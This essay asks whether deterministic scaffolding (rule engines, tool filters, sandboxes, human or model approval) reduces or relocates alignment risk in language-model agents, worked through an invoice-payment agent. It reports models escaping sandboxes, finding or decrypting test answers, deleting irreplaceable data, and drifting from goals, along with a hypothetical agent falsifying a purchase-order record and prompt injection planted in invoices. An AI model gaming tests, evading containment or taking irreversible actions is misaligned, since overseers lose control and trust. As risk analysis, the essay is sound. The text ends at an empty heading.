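# Does deterministic scaffolding around language models reduce alignment risk or relocate it?

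## The parts of a scaffolded language model

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot send an email, move money or remember yesterday's conversation. Developers add those abilities with ordinary software, called a scaffold, that feeds the model text, stores state, runs tools and controls what happens to its output. The model and scaffold together form a composite agent. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, does not count anything that alters the model's internals, such as further training, as scaffolding. Many engineers now call the same layer a "harness". *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) notes that some writers use "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run and "harness" for the program that executes it, but the distinction is less clear in practice because running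 systems keep rebuilding the scaffold's contents.

The scaffold greatly affects what a model can do. Gertler and colleagues cite a test of mobile-app programming on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one coding scaffold and 12% in another. It is much less clear whether the scaffold affects alignment risk as much. Alignment risk here means the expected harm from a system pursuing goals, or using methods, that the people it serves did not intend.

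### From one call to an agent

A call to a model starts with a prompt, the text that the scaffold sends. Software splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model scores every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, a routine called the decoder picks one token, and the computation repeats with that token added to the text.

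Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case, a customer-support agent with four candidate tokens. The scores are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a question and −1.0 for denying the request. The probability of token *i* is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

where z(i) is its score, the sum runs over all the candidates, and T, the "temperature", is a setting the developer chooses. At T = 1 the four probabilities come to 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. A decoder that always takes the likeliest token looks up the order every time. One that samples from the probabilities denies the request about once in fifty runs, and lowering T to 0.5 cuts that to about once in a thousand.

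In a chat window, an unlikely token usually results in a slightly odd phrase. The consequences are more serious once the output triggers actions, which takes only a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the prompt to the model, which either answers the user or requests a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the program runs it, appends the result to the prompt and calls the model again, until the model answers without requesting a tool. The program also provides the memory by sending the conversation so far with each new call, and it replaces the conversation with a shorter version when it grows too long. Raschka's *Components of A Coding Agent* defines an agent in these terms, as "a loop that uses a model plus tools, memory, and environment feedback".

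### What an action passes through

The usual parts of a scaffolded language model are a stored goal, a planner, the model call, a rule engine, a tool filter, an isolated environment and human approval. Products arrange these parts differently, and some leave parts out.

The stored goal is text in a prompt or file that describes what the system is for, and part of its appeal is that people can read it. Storage is deterministic, so the same file always yields the same text, but what the model does with that text depends on its training. O'Neill (2026) argues in *Grounded Inference* that engineers mistake prompts for commands, when a prompt only shifts the probabilities of the next token. A rule that a developer writes into the prompt, such as "never pay the same invoice twice", also only shifts those probabilities. This is a stated rule, and it works only if the model follows it. An enforced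 rule is one that code applies to an action whatever the model outputs.

A planner breaks the goal into steps. It is often another model call rather than fixed code. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes a coding agent in which the main agent launches a second one with read-only tools and a planning prompt, and the resulting plan goes to the user for approval. In Codex, the plan is a list that the model updates through a tool. Developers can instead write the steps in code, which makes the planner deterministic but loses much of the flexibility that made them want a model.

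The model call, which is the learned part in every design, then produces a request that names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. At this point nothing has happened outside the computer's memory.

The next part is the rule engine, a program that compares each request with written rules. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells one that runs outside the agent's own code and intercepts traffic between the agent and its tools, according to *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* explains that the engine blocks every action unless a rule permits it, and that a prohibition overrides a permission. Identical requests always get the same decision, so the engine is deterministic. However, a language model may have helped write the rules, because administrators can describe a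 rule in English and have a model translate it into code.

A tool filter limits which tools the model can call. In the AWS product, the filter is also deterministic. Before the model call, the software works out which tools the rules would always deny and leaves them off the list that the model receives.

Approved requests run in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the operating system restricts which files, networks and programs the agent can reach. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that passwords kept out of the sandbox can't leak from inside it, whoever or whatever is at fault. The boundary is deterministic, but it covers only what its builders put inside it. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox applies to its own command-line tool, while tools from outside servers have to supply their own guardrails. Gertler and colleagues add that sandboxes and permissions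 fail separately. An agent inside an intact sandbox can still destroy workspace files it had no authority to touch, and a cautious approval policy cannot contain a process that has already escaped.

The last part is a person who approves or rejects proposed actions. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approved roughly 93% of permission prompts, and that people paid less attention to each prompt the more of them they saw. The falling attention is more worrying than the approval rate, since most of the requests may have been fine. Anthropic has since offered a mode in which a second model does the approving, and that model lets through about 17% of the overeager actions it should catch. So the part labeled "human" in a diagram may be a learned model. Even when a person does the approving, an available takeover button does not prove effective control, as *From Language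 Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns.

### One invoice

Suppose a company runs an agent that reads invoices and proposes payments. Code rejects payments to suppliers who are not on an approved list, and a person must approve any payment above $10,000. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes a similar commercial agent that monitors a mailbox for invoices, matches each to a known vendor and drafts the accounting entry, but a person must approve every draft. AWS's *Policy Integration Examples* uses the same $10,000 threshold in a rule that permits only transfers below that amount.

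An invoice for $12,400 arrives from a furniture supplier on the list.

| Component | Kind | What happens to the invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Stored goal | Fixed text, which a learned model interprets | The scaffold puts "pay valid invoices by their due date" into the prompt |
| Planner | Learned | A model call lists the steps: read the invoice, find the matching order, check for an earlier payment, propose payment |
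| Model call | Learned | The model outputs a request to pay supplier 0417 the sum of $12,400 |
| Rule engine | Deterministic | Code finds 0417 on the list and lets the request continue, then marks it for approval because 12,400 exceeds 10,000 |
| Tool filter | Deterministic | Code confirms that the agent may use the payment-proposal tool; it has no tool for adding suppliers or changing bank details |
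| Isolated environment | Deterministic | The tool writes a draft payment in a process that holds no bank passwords |
| Human approval | Human | An accountant compares the draft with the invoice, then releases or rejects it |

The code compares 10,000 with the number that the model read from the invoice. If the model had dropped a digit and requested $1,240, the code would have applied its rule correctly and no accountant would have reviewed the request. AWS makes the same distinction in its example of a discount rule, where the customer's membership tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, while the order quantity comes from the model's request. The rule can reject a quantity outside the allowed range, but it cannot check whether a quantity inside the range is true.

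### Deterministic is not the same as correct

A deterministic component gives the same output for the same input and state. That is a claim about repeatability and nothing else.

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that a deterministic rule can produce the same wrong result on every run. The government wanted to recover overpaid welfare benefits. According to ACS, the Australian Computer Society, the scheme divided a person's annual income by 26 to estimate their income for each fortnight, and automatically raised a debt where the estimate differed from what the person had reported. If someone earned $26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second, the rule assigned them $1,000 for every fortnight, including those for which they had truthfully reported zero. About 526,000 people received debt notices. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) reports that the public inquiry found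 the scheme produced inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income.

Verifying a program means proving mathematically that it matches a written specification, which is a stronger property than repeatability. The developers of seL4, an operating-system core with such a proof, caution that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The AWS product runs a more modest analysis on its rules. It catches mistakes such as a refund rule that can never permit anything because it requires a customer to be both a gold member and a platinum member. But it can't catch an administrator typing $100,000 where the company wanted $10,000, because the resulting rule contains no contradiction. A specification gap is the difference between a rule as written and what its author wanted.

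Safety is a separate matter because it depends on what happens in the world. Both of the invoice agent's rules can work exactly as written and still allow a $9,000 payment to a listed supplier for goods that never arrived.

Determinism also doesn't separate code from models as cleanly as the usual contrast implies, because models can be made deterministic too. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, reports sending one prompt to a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero, the setting at which the decoder always takes the likeliest token. The model gave 80 different answers, mainly because servers process requests in batches whose size varies with demand. Batch size changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. Rewriting the routines so that batch size no longer mattered made all 1,000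 answers identical. O'Neill calls exact reproducibility practically infeasible at the scale large companies need, but the experiment suggests that it is slower rather than infeasible. On a smaller model, a batch of work that had taken 26 seconds took 42.

A model made repeatable in this way would misread the same invoice identically every time. Enforced rules must therefore be attractive for another reason, and the better candidate is that people can read them. An auditor can read a ten-line payment rule and work out what it will do with any request, which nobody can yet do for a large language model.

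### Three sources of harm

Anthropic groups the risks of agents by their source. A user may misuse the system, as when an employee tells the invoice agent to pay a friend's company that supplied nothing. The model may misbehave by taking a harmful action that no one asked for, such as recording a missing purchase order as found so that a payment goes out by its due date. An outsider may also attack the system, for example by hiding instructions to the agent in an invoice, a technique called prompt injection.

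One control can help against all of these, as withholding the bank passwords does, but evidence about one applies less readily to the others. A test that plants malicious text in invoices measures resistance to outsiders, and a good score doesn't show how the model behaves in ordinary work, with genuine invoices and a deadline. Alignment mainly concerns that ordinary behaviour, so the main concern from here on is misbehaviour by the model, and misuse and attack are discussed where they bear on it.

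Anthropic reports such misbehaviour in its own models, which have escaped a sandbox to complete a task, searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test, and recognised a benchmark they were running on and decrypted its answer key. It also observes that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected routes to a goal, often past restrictions that nobody had thought to write down. Anthropic concludes that developers should build the hard boundary first and steer the model second, which is close to AWS's position. But the observation about more capable models is also the sceptics' best evidence.

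Some people think scaffolding reduces alignment risk because a model's bad decision does no harm until other software carries it out. They expect rules outside the model, which people can check and the model cannot change, to prevent much of the harm whatever the model tends to do. Others think scaffolding relocates the risk because such rules stop only what the people who wrote them foresaw and described correctly. In their view, the danger moves into the rules, the connections between components, and the judgement of the people who write rules and give approvals, and a more capable model will find more of the gaps in all of these.

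## What counts as reducing a risk and what counts as relocating it

Two people can disagree about whether a scaffold reduces risk or relocates it and both be right, because they may be comparing it with different things. A language model with no scaffold can't pay an invoice, so every scaffold seems to add risk by comparison. A more useful baseline is the same model in the simplest loop that can do the job, with tools but no guardrails. From here on, "bare model" refers to this second baseline.

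### Reduction, relocation and addition

Expected harm is a sum over all the ways a system can fail:

H = n(1)·d(1) + n(2)·d(2) + …

where n(i) is the expected number of failures of type i over a fixed amount of work, and d(i) is the damage each one does to everyone it affects.

A change to the scaffold reduces risk if the total, H, falls for the same work done. It relocates risk if harm falls at one component and rises at another, or if harm passes to other people. It adds risk if it creates a failure that the bare model did not have, which adds a term to the sum. One change can do all three, because only the first definition depends on the total.

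Suppose the invoice agent handles 10,000 invoices, and 1% of them lead to a harmful proposal that costs the company $1,000 if carried out. Without scaffolding, the company loses $100,000. It installs a filter that stops 95% of the harmful proposals, which cuts that loss to $5,000. But the filter also delays 200 genuine invoices, and each delay costs the supplier $100. For ten other suppliers, the filter's confirmation gets lost and the scaffold sends a $1,000 payment twice.

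The filter reduces risk, because total harm has fallen from $100,000 to $35,000. It has also shifted $20,000 of harm onto suppliers and added $10,000 through a new failure, a duplicate payment. The company's own accounts would show a loss of $15,000 and omit the suppliers' losses. The duplicate payment is an ordinary software fault rather than a misaligned goal, but it belongs in the comparison because the filter introduced it.

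Failures that scaffolding adds are easy to blame on the model. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, scanned the logs of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the coordinating agent, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The dataset's human annotators mostly blamed a different agent. Wang and colleagues also cite a benchmark on which simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

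Relocating a risk can still be worthwhile if the harm moves somewhere people can measure it. *Grounded Scaling* (Ding and Wang, 2026) makes this case about training. A model that trains repeatedly on its own output tends to degrade. A checker that admits only verified examples prevents this, but the model then drifts towards whatever the checker wrongly accepts. Ding and Wang describe this as relocating the collapse, and they prefer it because people can measure the checker's error from outside. A similar defence seems to apply to a written payment rule. The defence is weaker when the harm moves to a reviewer whose attention nobody measures.

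### Likelihood, damage and growth

In May 2026 Anthropic's engineers split the risk of deploying agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. They think better safeguards and training have steadily lowered the likelihood, while the potential damage, or "blast radius", "only grows as capabilities and access expand". Different parts of a scaffold affect different factors. The invoice filter makes a harmful payment less likely, while a fixed ceiling on payments limits the damage from each harmful payment without changing how often they happen.

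Lowering one factor gives people a reason to raise the other. Side effects aside, the company's owner might feel reassured by the filter and handle ten times as many invoices, each worth five times as much.

| | Bare agent | With filter | With filter, after expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Harmful proposals | 100 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Harmful payments | 100 | 5 | 50 |
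| Cost of each | $1,000 | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| Total loss | $100,000 | $5,000 | $250,000 |
| Loss per invoice | $10 | $0.50 | $2.50 |

Total loss is now two and a half times what it was before the company had a filter, while loss per invoice has fallen from $10 to $2.50.

Comparing losses with and without the filter on the same workload shows whether it works. Without the filter, the agent would have lost $5 million on the expanded workload, so the filter still stops 95% of the harm and still reduces risk by the definition above. The owner can decide whether the agent is worth running by comparing the loss per invoice with what each invoice saves in clerical work. An insurer or regulator estimating how much harm to expect needs the total loss, which has gone up.

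Whether the filter caused the increase depends on what the owner would have done without it. If the owner would have expanded anyway, the filter saved $4.75 million. If the owner expanded only because of the filter, it raised the total loss by $150,000, though ten times as much work was done. A filter that lets 5% through leaves the total loss unchanged when exposure grows twentyfold, and here exposure grew fiftyfold.

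Anthropic's account is some evidence that real developers behave like this owner. Its engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. They also write that "a tight perimeter also means you can relax oversight", and supply a ready-made container so that Claude Code can run unattended. This is one company describing its own practice, and it doesn't show that total harm has risen. Wider access isn't automatic either. In April 2026 Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because it judged the blast radius too high. But it expected to release similarly capable models more broadly as safeguards matured, which is the same reasoning the invoice owner used.

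### When layers multiply

A natural reply is that nobody should rely on one filter. If two filters each miss 5% of harmful proposals and their errors are independent, together they let through 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. The general formula is

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed)

and independence is the special case in which the first filter's miss tells you nothing about the second. If the second filter misses 60% of what the first missed, the pair lets through 0.05 × 0.6, or 3%, which is twelve times as much. On the original 100 harmful proposals, the expected loss is $3,000 instead of $250. Each filter's own miss rate is 5% in both cases, so testing the filters separately can't reveal the difference.

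*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the extreme example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten would fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together. Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques, most of them ways of training or designing models, and tentatively concluded that many have the same weaknesses.

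Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured the overlap in what guardrails on agents' actions miss. The test set held 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a guardrail should block. One layer was a deterministic set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the harmful actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% that independence predicts. If two judges that each missed 10.5% were independent, they would have missed 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%, so the second judge missed about half of what the first missed. Using judges from different companies helped little.

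This is probably the best evidence here in favour of deterministic layers, because the rules failed on different actions from the models. Their predictability had little to do with it. Yang found no dependence between the rules and the judges, but cautions that the data were too thin to establish independence and that no attacker was adapting to the guardrails. Even if their errors are independent, the rules can still perform poorly. On a set of actions that the default rules did not target, many of them in cloud administration, the rules missed 52.9%.

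Yang also found that a component can improve without reducing what the whole system misses. An extra pack of cloud rules cut the rule layer's own misses by 20%, but it stopped nothing new when added to a stack that already had three judges, because the judges were already catching the additional actions it caught.

Judges could also send an action to a human instead of allowing or blocking it, and one judge did this with 47 of the 560. That judge missed 1.4% if sending an action to a human counts as stopping it, and 9.8% if it doesn't. Changing how these actions were counted reversed five of Yang's conclusions. By the definitions above, the judge relocated those decisions to a human reviewer. Whether this reduced any risk depends on what the reviewer does, and Yang had no data on that.

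Other work suggests that shared errors among models are common. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate that ten model judges carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. Because that figure covers only questions both models got wrong, it can't go into the filter formula. More worryingly, more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, which suggests that better judges could make the layers more correlated.

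Rules written by people can also fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which people independently wrote programs from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Two payment rules written by the same finance team could easily miss the same cases.

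### Long chains of steps

When a task needs many steps to go right in a row, even a small chance of failure at each step compounds. In Ding and Wang's formal version of the argument, if each step succeeds with probability δ, the steps are independent and the agent never retries, then all k steps succeed with probability δ^k. Their example is a six-step purchasing task, which succeeds 53% of the time at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.99, a 100-step task succeeds about 37% of the time.

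Ding and Wang mainly blame websites and services that give agents inconsistent or wrong results, and they doubt that scaffolding can make up for this. A scaffold can shorten the chain by grouping steps and saving progress. But where a model chooses the tool or judges the result, the scaffold adds steps that can fail. If each of the 100 steps needed one more model decision that was also 99% reliable, the chain would have 200 steps and succeed about 13% of the time. Having code make those decisions instead of a model helps only if the code is correct.

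The formula assumes that accuracy is constant and independent across steps, and that one error makes the whole task fail. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) states both assumptions, but real agents violate them.

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs with human labels for mistakes. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one, so errors cluster. Clustering weakens a stack of filters because it makes them more likely to all miss at once. But it can help a chain, where every step must succeed, because more of the errors fall in runs that had already failed. If nine runs in ten are flawless and every step in the tenth has a reliability of 0.9, average reliability is still 0.99 a step, but about 90% of 100-step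 runs succeed, compared with 37% if errors were independent. Ding and Wang allow for clustering in a lemma, and reply that success still decays towards zero as chains get longer unless some share of runs never fails.

Measured success rates can fall below or above the formula's predictions. In *Beyond pass@1* (2026), one model completed 75.8% of short tasks. The formula predicts about 33% for tasks four times as long, but the model completed only 22.2%. The paper attributes such shortfalls to errors that persist from step to step. Clustered errors alone would push success above the prediction, so the individual steps were probably also getting harder. Average success across all ten models in the same test levelled off, at 50.5% on long tasks and 52.1% on very long ones.

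The assumption that agents never repair an error matters more. Ding and Wang correctly point out that even with retries, success falls exponentially with the number of steps, but the decline can become very slow. If an agent gets two independent attempts at each step, reliability per step rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 99%. This only works if the system can detect that the first attempt failed and if that attempt did nothing irreversible.

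Agents seem to fail to recover from mistakes mainly because they don't notice them. Rahman and colleagues found that agents solved the task in only 30.5% of the runs that contained a mistake. The figure was 72% in software engineering, where failing tests expose errors, and 19% in general computer use. They conclude that recovery depends on the task and the environment's feedback rather than on the scaffold. But the scaffolds ran on different tasks, and a scaffold that runs tests after each change itself supplies feedback.

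Wang and colleagues found that in 72% of 95 failed runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents ignored it in 88% of those cases. These figures are rough because a language model annotated the runs, and a sample of failures can't show how often agents do use such evidence. They still suggest room for improvement. Wang and colleagues also built a simple model with invented but plausible error rates. In it, raising the chance of repair from zero to 25% per step increases a run's chance of surviving 100 steps from about 10% to about 60%.

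*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent compounding as a useful null model rather than a confirmed law, which seems right. The 37% figure is a poor forecast of how often a particular agent will finish, but it is a reason to measure how often that agent repairs its errors.

The figure also measures task completion, which is different from avoiding harm. An invoice agent may stall at step 40 without hurting anyone, or do damage on the way to finishing. Rahman and colleagues' safety audit flagged 65 unsafe actions, none of them necessary for the task and 75% of them irreversible. In one run, the agent ran out of disk space, cleared the largest directory it could find and destroyed the only copy of a long-running experiment. The benchmark still scored the run as solved. For alignment risk, the relevant count is the number of chances to do something that no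 later step can undo. If each step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing such harm, the chance that it happens at least once is about 1% in a 100-step run and nearly 10% if a scaffold keeps the agent going for 1,000 steps.

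## Where a composite agent's goals could reside

The agent that destroyed the experiment had a written task, and nothing in the task called for what it did. Whether it had the wrong goal or only a bad method depends on what its goal was. It is not obvious where to look for the goal of a system built from a model, a text file, some code and the people who maintain them. An engineer needs to know where the goal is to decide what to repair. Editing the invoice agent's text file will correct the goal if it is in that file, but may do nothing if it is in the model.

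Part of the difficulty is that people use "goal" for several different things:

- The stated goal is the one in the prompt, a file or the code. For the invoice agent it is "pay valid invoices by their due date".
- The effective goal is the outcome the whole system steers towards, which shows in what it does when circumstances change or something gets in its way.
- A disposition is what a trained model tends to do, such as finishing a task rather than reporting that it can't.
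- A constraint rules out actions without giving the system anything to aim at. The $10,000 approval threshold is a constraint.
- A value is what the people behind the system care about, and the reason they wrote the goal. The company wants to pay what it owes and nothing else.

The company's values, the stated goal, the threshold and the model's dispositions usually favour the same action. They diverge when, say, a $9,000 invoice is due today and its purchase order is missing. The company's values favour holding the payment. So does the stated goal, if "valid" implies a matching order, but the goal also mentions the due date. The threshold doesn't apply to a sum this small. A model with a strong disposition to finish tasks might record the missing order as found. If the agent did that regularly, its effective goal would be closer to clearing invoices on time than to paying valid ones.

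### Splitting an agent into parts

One account of AI agents splits agency into four features instead of assuming, as most discussion does, that each agent is a single thing like a person. Goals are what the agent acts to achieve, situational awareness is an understanding of the relevant facts, planning capacity is the ability to choose actions that serve the goals, and implementation capacity is the ability to act in the world. For example, someone has all four if they want tea, know where the kettle is, decide to go to the kitchen and can walk there.

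Different parties can also supply the parts of an agent. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma, the doctor provides the knowledge, the plan and the treatment, while the patient's wishes provide the goal. The account calls whatever joins the parts "scaffolding", which is broader than the software sense of the word. In the invoice agent, the file supplies the goal, the payment tool supplies the implementation capacity, and the model does most of the planning. The model also supplies some of the awareness, because it reads the invoices. Misreading one can ruin a plan as thoroughly as a bad motive can.

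If the parts do separate, a model could plan excellently for other people's goals without having any of its own. The account leaves open whether this is true of strong, general planners. Planning without ulterior motives seems possible in the abstract, since people can work out how a burglar would enter their house without wanting to burgle it. But training a system to plan well across many tasks might also give it a goal, or its developers might have inserted one. Bias is a milder problem. A friend who never suggests breaking the law gives biased advice, but that bias is unlikely to lead to an attempt to gain power.

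### A substitution test

An engineer could investigate where the agent's goals reside by replacing one part at a time, adding an obstacle, and checking whether the system steers towards a different outcome. For the invoice agent, the obstacle can be the missing purchase order. The engineer runs the agent a few hundred times and counts how often it holds the invoice and how often it falsifies the record. The engineer then repeats the test with a different model, a rewritten goal, different code, and different people writing the rules, restoring the original part after each test.

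The test would show very little without the obstacle, because an agent that aims to make valid payments and one that aims to empty the queue behave identically when every invoice is valid. Even one obstacle may not be enough. If the code removes the payment tool, payments stop, but an agent that then asks a colleague to make the transfer by hand still has the same effective goal. The replacement model must also be capable of both responses, or evaluators will mistake inability for a different goal.

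Parts can combine as well. Suppose the agent falsified the record at these invented rates:

| | "Pay valid invoices by their due date" | "Never pay without a matching order, even if late" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 4% |
| Model B | 5% | 3% |

An engineer who rewrote the file under model A would conclude that it contains the goal, while one who rewrote it under model B would conclude that it hardly matters. Both measurements would be correct, so the test has to include swapping components in combination.

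### The model's weights

There is a strong case that a composite agent's goals reside in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, whenever changing the model alone changes what the system steers towards. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this test on models from 2025 and earlier. Each model managed a simulated investment fund and was told to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders pressed it to cut emissions instead. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted away from profit, while every newer model kept to it apart from minor fluctuations. The instructions and the kind of pressure were the same, so the difference came from the models.

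Combining several copies of a model may not weaken its leanings. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) found that the majority view in groups of agents after discussion was consistently close to the answer the underlying model gave on its own.

However, the same weights can pay invoices for one company and book flights for another, so they can't by themselves contain the goal of paying this company's suppliers. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) looked for goals in the internal states of a coding model. They count an internal state as a goal if the model forms it before acting, can realise it by different means, and sustains it while acting. When they gave the model short lists of programming tasks, they found 122 attention heads, components that fetch information from earlier text, whose output encoded the next task before the model began writing it. Copying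 that output into a program in another language usually made the model carry out the same task there.

It was less clear how the model sustained the goal. The model has 64 layers, and passing a state forward to a later token uses at least one. The goal became readable only around layer 40, which leaves enough layers to carry it about 24 tokens, yet it regularly lasted well beyond 30. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps re-reading the task description and comparing it with the work done so far. To check, they replaced what a wider set of 250 heads read from the task description with the corresponding internal states from a different description. The model then did the task in that other description about 94% of the time.

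In that setting, the goal came from the text, and the weights provided the ability to pursue it. But the tasks were short, and Sen Sharma and colleagues report that models of this size did not reliably keep to a goal when they met obstacles. An agent's response to obstacles reveals its effective goals, so a disposition in the weights could still determine what the agent does when a purchase order is missing.

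### The goal written as text

If a model looks up its goal in text whenever it needs it, the text starts to look like part of the model's memory. Clark and Chalmers (1998) made a similar argument about people in *The Extended Mind*. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to see an exhibition, so he looks up the museum's address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga wants to see it too, remembers the address and walks there. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, just as Inga believed it before she recalled the address, because the notebook entry guides his actions in the same way that her memory guides hers.

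"The Extended Mind" also describes Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto, but his notebook lists the museum's address as 51st Street, so he walks there. Only the notebooks differ, so the difference in belief must lie in them.

Clark and Chalmers's argument is about beliefs, and Otto's wish to see the exhibition stays in his head. They mention desires only in passing, suggesting that a waiter who knows a regular customer's favourite meals might hold part of what the customer wants. Applying the argument to a goal in a file therefore goes beyond what they argued, though their conditions fit that case fairly well.

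"The Extended Mind" sets as its first condition that Otto rarely acts without consulting his notebook when the information in it is relevant. The invoice agent meets this condition more fully than Otto does, because its scaffold puts the goal into every prompt. It would fail the condition if the scaffold dropped the goal when shortening a long conversation.

The information must also be available without difficulty. A goal stated in one sentence of a prompt meets this condition, but a goal spread over a forty-page payments policy that the agent has to search may not.

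Otto automatically endorses what he reads, but models differ in whether they do the same. Halfway through some runs, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in the standing instructions from maximising profit to minimising emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, although the version of Sonnet that reasons before answering usually switched. In a separate test, the developer's instructions gave one goal and a user's message gave the opposite one. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the developer in every run, while the Gemini models mostly followed the user.

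Finally, each entry is in Otto's notebook because he consciously endorsed it in the past. The invoice agent fails this condition, since a developer wrote its goal. Clark and Chalmers call this condition arguable and regard the other three as crucial. Under those three, a goal in the same file can be the system's own with one model but not with another.

The disputed requirement of past endorsement matters most when someone tampers with the text. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had slipped into his notebook, but give no firm answer. The same question arises about a goal when an attacker hides instructions in an invoice. The planted goal can be the system's own only if past endorsement is unnecessary. The expected harm is the same in either case, because the money still leaves the account.

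Another of Menon and colleagues' experiments is the hardest to reconcile with the idea that an agent's goal resides in its written instructions. Newer models took over the fund after GPT-4o-mini had drifted from its goal. They received the original instructions and the record of what GPT-4o-mini had said and done. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had kept to the goal when they ran the fund from the start, continued the drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini returned to pursuing profit. For the models that drifted, the record had more influence than the stated goal, even though nobody had written the record as a goal.

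The scaffold stores that record as text too, but someone who reads only the goal file will miss it. This complicates the argument by the philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that readable goals make agents safer. It also complicates the substitution test, because swapping the model while keeping its history changes only part of what guides the system. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), which introduced the fund simulation, found that adding emphatic reminders of the goal significantly reduced drift, though drift still varied substantially between models.

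### The code that selects and stops

Code can change a system's final decision without changing anything the model reads or computes. Voting theory provides a clear example. Suppose a company has three language models check each payment, which should go ahead only if the supplier is verified and the amount is correct.

| | Supplier verified? | Amount correct? | Pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
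| Checker 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Checker 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The code approves the payment if it takes a majority vote on each question and then applies the rule, but rejects the payment if it takes a majority vote on whether to approve it. The checkers' answers are identical in both cases and each checker is consistent, so the difference in outcome comes entirely from the aggregation code.

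List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma. Their example, taken from legal scholarship, is a court of three judges who must decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant breached it. They also prove that no procedure can accept every combination of consistent individual judgments, treat all members alike and all propositions alike, and still guarantee group judgments that are complete and consistent and include everything that follows from them.

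The company therefore has to choose what to give up. It can have the checkers vote only on the two questions and derive the payment decision from the results, which treats propositions differently, or it can give one checker the final say, which treats members differently. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (2026) describes several such choices in systems of language models, including ranked voting, approval voting and a new agent that judges all the answers and writes its own. If the checkers vote on both questions and the payment, and the company keeps a log, an auditor could find a rejected payment whose supplier and amount had both passed.

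The choice of voting method affects how strict the system is. Suppose each checker answers each question correctly 90% of the time and errors are independent. Voting by question then approves a sound invoice 94.5% of the time, compared with 90.5% for voting on the payment. If the supplier is genuine but the amount is wrong, the approval rates are 2.7% and 2.3%. Voting by question therefore holds up fewer sound invoices but lets slightly more bad ones through.

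Stopping rules can matter even more. One scaffold might end the run when a tool rejects a request, while another calls the model again until a payment appears in the log. With the same model and goal, the second scaffold gives the agent many more chances to get around the missing purchase order.

Neither kind of code pursues a payment by itself, though. If the company replaced the three checkers with models that approve everything, both voting procedures would pay every invoice. The retry loop needs a model that can come up with something new to try. This code looks more like a constraint, or an amplifier of whatever the model tends to do, than a place where a goal resides. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* makes a related objection, arguing that the dilemma bears on how to design institutions but doesn't show that groups have minds. An engineer deciding which component to change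 needs only the point about design.

### The people who wrote the rules

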